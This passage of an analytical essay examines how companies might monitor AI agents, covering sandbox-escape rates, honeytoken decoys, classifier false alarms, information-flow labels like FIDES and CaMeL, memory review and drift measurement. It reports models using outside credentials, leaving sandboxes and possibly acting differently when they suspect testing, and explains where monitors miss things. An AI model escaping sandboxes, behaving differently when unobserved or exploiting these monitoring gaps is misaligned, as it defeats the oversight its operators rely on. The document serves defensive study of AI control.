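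Anthropic also published results on outside credentials, such as passwords and access keys, when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These percentages can't be combined with those for unjustified use because they measure different things, but both sets show a steep fall within a few months. The results call for caution because Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

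### Decoy passwords

A company can also plant fake credentials, called honeytokens, in places where its agents have no reason to look. When an agent opens a file, the scaffold normally sends the contents to the model in the next request. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes a system in which a filter checks each request for honeytokens and blocks any request that contains one, so the model never sees that file.

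Anthropic replayed 1,753 recorded sessions from its sandbox test. The agent had left the sandbox in 1,294 of them, and a decoy would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those, or 93%. A replay doesn't show what the agent would have done after the block.

Accidental false alarms should be very rare. There are 62⁸, or about 218 trillion, strings of eight letters and digits. If a company's agents read a million items a day of 10,000 characters each, there are 10 billion places where a given string could begin, so a random decoy would turn up by chance about once in 60 years. The filter can check all that text in a couple of minutes on one processor core. The main drawback is that anyone who learns a decoy can put it in messages to the company's agents and block their requests until the company replaces it.

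A decoy only shows that an agent was in the wrong place, so it can't detect when an agent learns something dangerous from a place it was allowed to be.

### Classifiers and rare events

To catch that, a company can run a classifier, which may be a small language model, on everything the agent retrieves and block or flag anything that looks hazardous. Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a probe, which reads the agent's internal activity, can perform about as well with a fraction of the compute. Classifiers and probes run all the time, so they may still work on a model that keeps learning, when pre-release tests no longer apply, but Chan doesn't think they are enough by themselves.

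The difficulty is that hazardous items are rare. Suppose that a company's agents read a million items a day, of which ten are of real concern. The classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

| | Of concern | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

By Bayes' rule, fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. The odds that an item is of concern start at 1 to 99,999, and an alert is 900 times as likely for such an item as for any other (90% ÷ 0.1%), so the odds after an alert are about 1 to 111. If a person spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes 84 hours, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people.

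Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The high approval rate isn't a failure in itself, since most of the requests were probably fine. But a reviewer who has just dismissed many false alarms is likely to dismiss the next alert too.

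A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another classifier also catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly passes on only 1% of the false alarms, about 18 alerts a day remain, of which 8 are real. This assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes, but models trained on similar data often make the same ones. Anthropic's search of its transcripts used the same two stages, but the events were even rarer, with four incidents in 481 million transcripts. Even if Claude's review had been wrong about only one in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, the company would have had 920 false alarms to check.

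Companies are under pressure to flag less. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, and that the company considers the safeguards just as strong. If it is right, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. (These classifiers check what users ask for, not what agents retrieve, but the trade-off is the same.)

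The number of documents an agent needs to read also matters. Suppose most documents on a hazardous subject look ordinary, so each has only a 5% chance of raising an alert. An agent that reads 100 of them has a 0.6% chance of raising no alerts (0.95¹⁰⁰). One that learns the same amount from 10 has a 60% chance. Better sample efficiency could therefore make the same classifier much less effective.

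### Labels that follow information around

Classifiers can be wrong about any particular item. Another approach is to label information by its source and apply fixed rules to the labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that does this by giving each piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it.

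When the agent combines data, the result's label keeps the restrictions of every source. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before the agent takes an action with consequences, such as sending an email, ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks it.

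Suppose an email from a stranger contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages. Once the agent has read the email, everything it decides is untrusted, so the rules stop it from forwarding anything. But they would also stop it from sending a harmless summary that the user had asked for. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted text in a variable, which the agent can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the agent needs to know something about the text, a second model that has no tools can answer a narrow question, such as whether the return window is longer than eleven days. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which leaves very little room for a hidden instruction.

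CaMeL, another system from 2025, is stricter. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A separate model reads the untrusted text, and nothing it reads can change the plan. This works for a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, but not for a request to do whatever the emails ask. For the second kind of request, FIDES lets the agent open the container but then restricts what it may do next.

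A system that labels each value an agent handles can block some actions that a sandbox can't. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that puts a secret in a plausible email. A sandbox that permits email can't stop this, but a system with labels can refuse that message and allow the rest.

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of tests that hide malicious instructions in emails, files and web pages. With the rules switched off, its extra machinery reduced the number of tasks completed by 6.3%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that with the rules on, labels reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%, because the agent has to give up whenever a rule blocks it.

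Kolluri and colleagues think this comparison is unfair, since real agents without labels ask a person to approve every important action. If the labelled agent may also ask, it needs to only when a rule blocks an action. On AgentDojo, this cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. The factor rose to 1.9 when the agent knew the rules and could plan around them. The agent could also ask about the data instead of the action. If an email lists ten jobs, a person can approve the email once instead of ten separate steps.

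FIDES and CaMeL are designed to stop outsiders from hijacking an agent or stealing data through it. They treat the agent's planning as trustworthy, so they aren't designed for an agent that learns something dangerous and acts on it. But sealed variables could help there too. An agent can log in to a system by passing a sealed password to the login tool, so the password doesn't end up in its context or notes. Costa and colleagues point out that labels block only direct flows of information, so someone who can see which tools an agent used may still be able to infer part of what was in the data.

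### Reviewing saved notes

An agent's notes are useful to monitor because they are much shorter than everything it reads and contain what it selected to keep. But people can read them only if the agent stores them as text, and some systems store memories as lists of numbers instead.

Abbas and colleagues argue that a company should manage an agent's memory like any other sensitive database. They say the company should decide what the agent may write to memory, which tasks may use each note, how long notes last and how to delete them, and should record where each note came from. They also suggest keeping new information in notes at first, watching how the agent uses it, and training only what proves reliable into the weights. They present no experiments, so it is unknown how much harm this would prevent.

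People can't read even all the notes that agents save. If 10,000 copies of an agent each finish ten tasks a day and write 1,000 tokens of notes after each task, they produce 100 million tokens a day, or about 75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so the company would need 625 readers. In practice, people would read a sample and leave the rest to a classifier, which would have the same problem of false alarms. But the classifier would have far less text to check than if it monitored everything the agents read. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens for every 1,000 it saves, its notes are a hundredth as long as what it reads.

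### Weight updates and drift

When an agent learns by updating its weights, the closest substitute for readable notes is a record of the data behind each update. If CodeBot, the imaginary programming assistant, started complying with requests it used to refuse, engineers could search that record for the conversations that taught it to comply. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring such records, keeping the parts of a network that govern safety separate from the parts that learn, and automatically repeating an evaluation when a model has changed too much from the version that passed. It says none of these ideas is fully developed.

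Abbas and colleagues offer a simple measure of how much a system's behavior has changed between versions. The developer gives the old and new versions the same requests and records whether each version answers, declines, acts or passes the request to a person. Drift is the share of requests on which the two versions choose differently. If 12 out of 1,000 change, drift is 1.2%, and someone can look at those 12. The measure misses any change within a category, such as when a model that used to give a safe answer now gives a dangerous one.

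Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a developer repeats its safety tests only when more than 1% of outcomes change from one version to the next. If each update changes 0.1% of outcomes, the developer never repeats the tests. But at Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, 100 updates take three weeks and could change 10% of outcomes. Comparing each version with the last one that passed the full tests avoids this problem.

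Facts change too, so an answer that was right in January may be wrong in July. Chan suggests testing for consistency instead, which doesn't require an up-to-date list of right answers. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, even after the laws change. CodeBot should give the same answer to a request whether or not the user complains about its first refusal. Researchers have yet to try such tests on models that keep learning.

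The Oxford group would eventually like to look inside the network. If researchers knew which 50 internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after every update that those features were intact. This check might reveal a problem before the model's behaviour changes, but nobody has the tools to do it yet.

### What the three views predict

If Byrnes is right, monitoring what a deployed agent reads and remembers would help little, because the dangerous system would appear in a laboratory before it was deployed. Limits on what it may read during testing would matter more.

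If knowledge is the bottleneck, the usefulness of monitoring depends on which knowledge is missing. Monitoring can't detect what is already in the weights. But if Reed is right that most skills take long practice on real work, an agent would need months or years of experience, which monitoring could detect. Fields like hacking are an exception, because most of the practice can happen inside an AI company and only the company keeps the logs.

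Monitoring is most valuable if the danger grows during deployment, because a good log would then help evaluators decide what to retest. If CodeBot had read a lot about software flaws since its last evaluation, they would retest its hacking ability first. The log wouldn't reveal that an agent's values had changed because it thought harder about things it already knew, though the agent's notes might.

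Current agents still produce a lot of material for a monitor to inspect. GPT-6.2 Astra used tens of millions of tokens in a typical run against AISI's hardest network. But it took about a third as long as the previous model, so the amount of material could shrink quickly.

### Harmless pieces and ordinary knowledge

An agent can infer a secret from items that are harmless on their own. Suppose a calendar shows the personnel department meeting a whole team on Friday, an equipment list shows the team's laptops due back that afternoon, and the door system shows their passes ending at six. An agent that reads all three can tell that the team is about to lose its jobs. No classifier would flag any of the items. Access labels don't help, because if all staff may read each item, the rules also let them read what the agent concludes from them.

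A filter on saved text does better here because it checks what the agent kept as well as what it read. An agent that works this out during a long task may well write it down, but the filter fails if the agent uses the conclusion immediately and saves nothing.

Much of the knowledge useful to an attacker is ordinary. Attackers and network administrators need many of the same manuals, so a classifier that flags those manuals will mostly flag administrators. Comparing what an agent reads with its task may help. For example, an agent assigned to return keyboards has no reason to study the company's firewall. The comparison doesn't help if the agent's task is to maintain the firewall.

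An agent can infer some of what people withhold, so restrictions on general knowledge will become less useful as models improve. But an attack on a particular company usually also depends on local facts that the agent can't infer, such as random passwords. Credentials are also easy to protect because the company already has a list of them. It can seal them in variables, search the agent's notes for them and change any it finds. Protecting them can stop an attack at its last step, even when the agent has legitimately learned everything else it needs.

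Other local facts are harder to tag. A search for a four-digit door code also returns many prices, dates and page numbers, and no exact search will find a description of where the guards stand.

### Private data in the logs

A complete record of what an agent reads contains its users' emails, medical questions and business plans, so anyone who breaks into it gets all of them at once. The agent's saved notes carry a similar risk. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers extracted private information from an agent's memory just by sending the agent messages.

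This is less of an issue in testing. Most of the transcripts that Anthropic searched came from its own tests and training, where most of its other automatic checks also run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors test runs for signs that a model is trying to leave its environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitoring customers' agents this closely would mean handling far more private data.

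A company can reduce the risk by logging only the address and label of each item, not its text. The log would show that an agent had opened the payroll folder without copying anyone's salary, but it would leave no text for a classifier to read later. Deleting logs quickly also protects users, but if Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, the record of the January incident would have been gone well before anyone looked for it in August.
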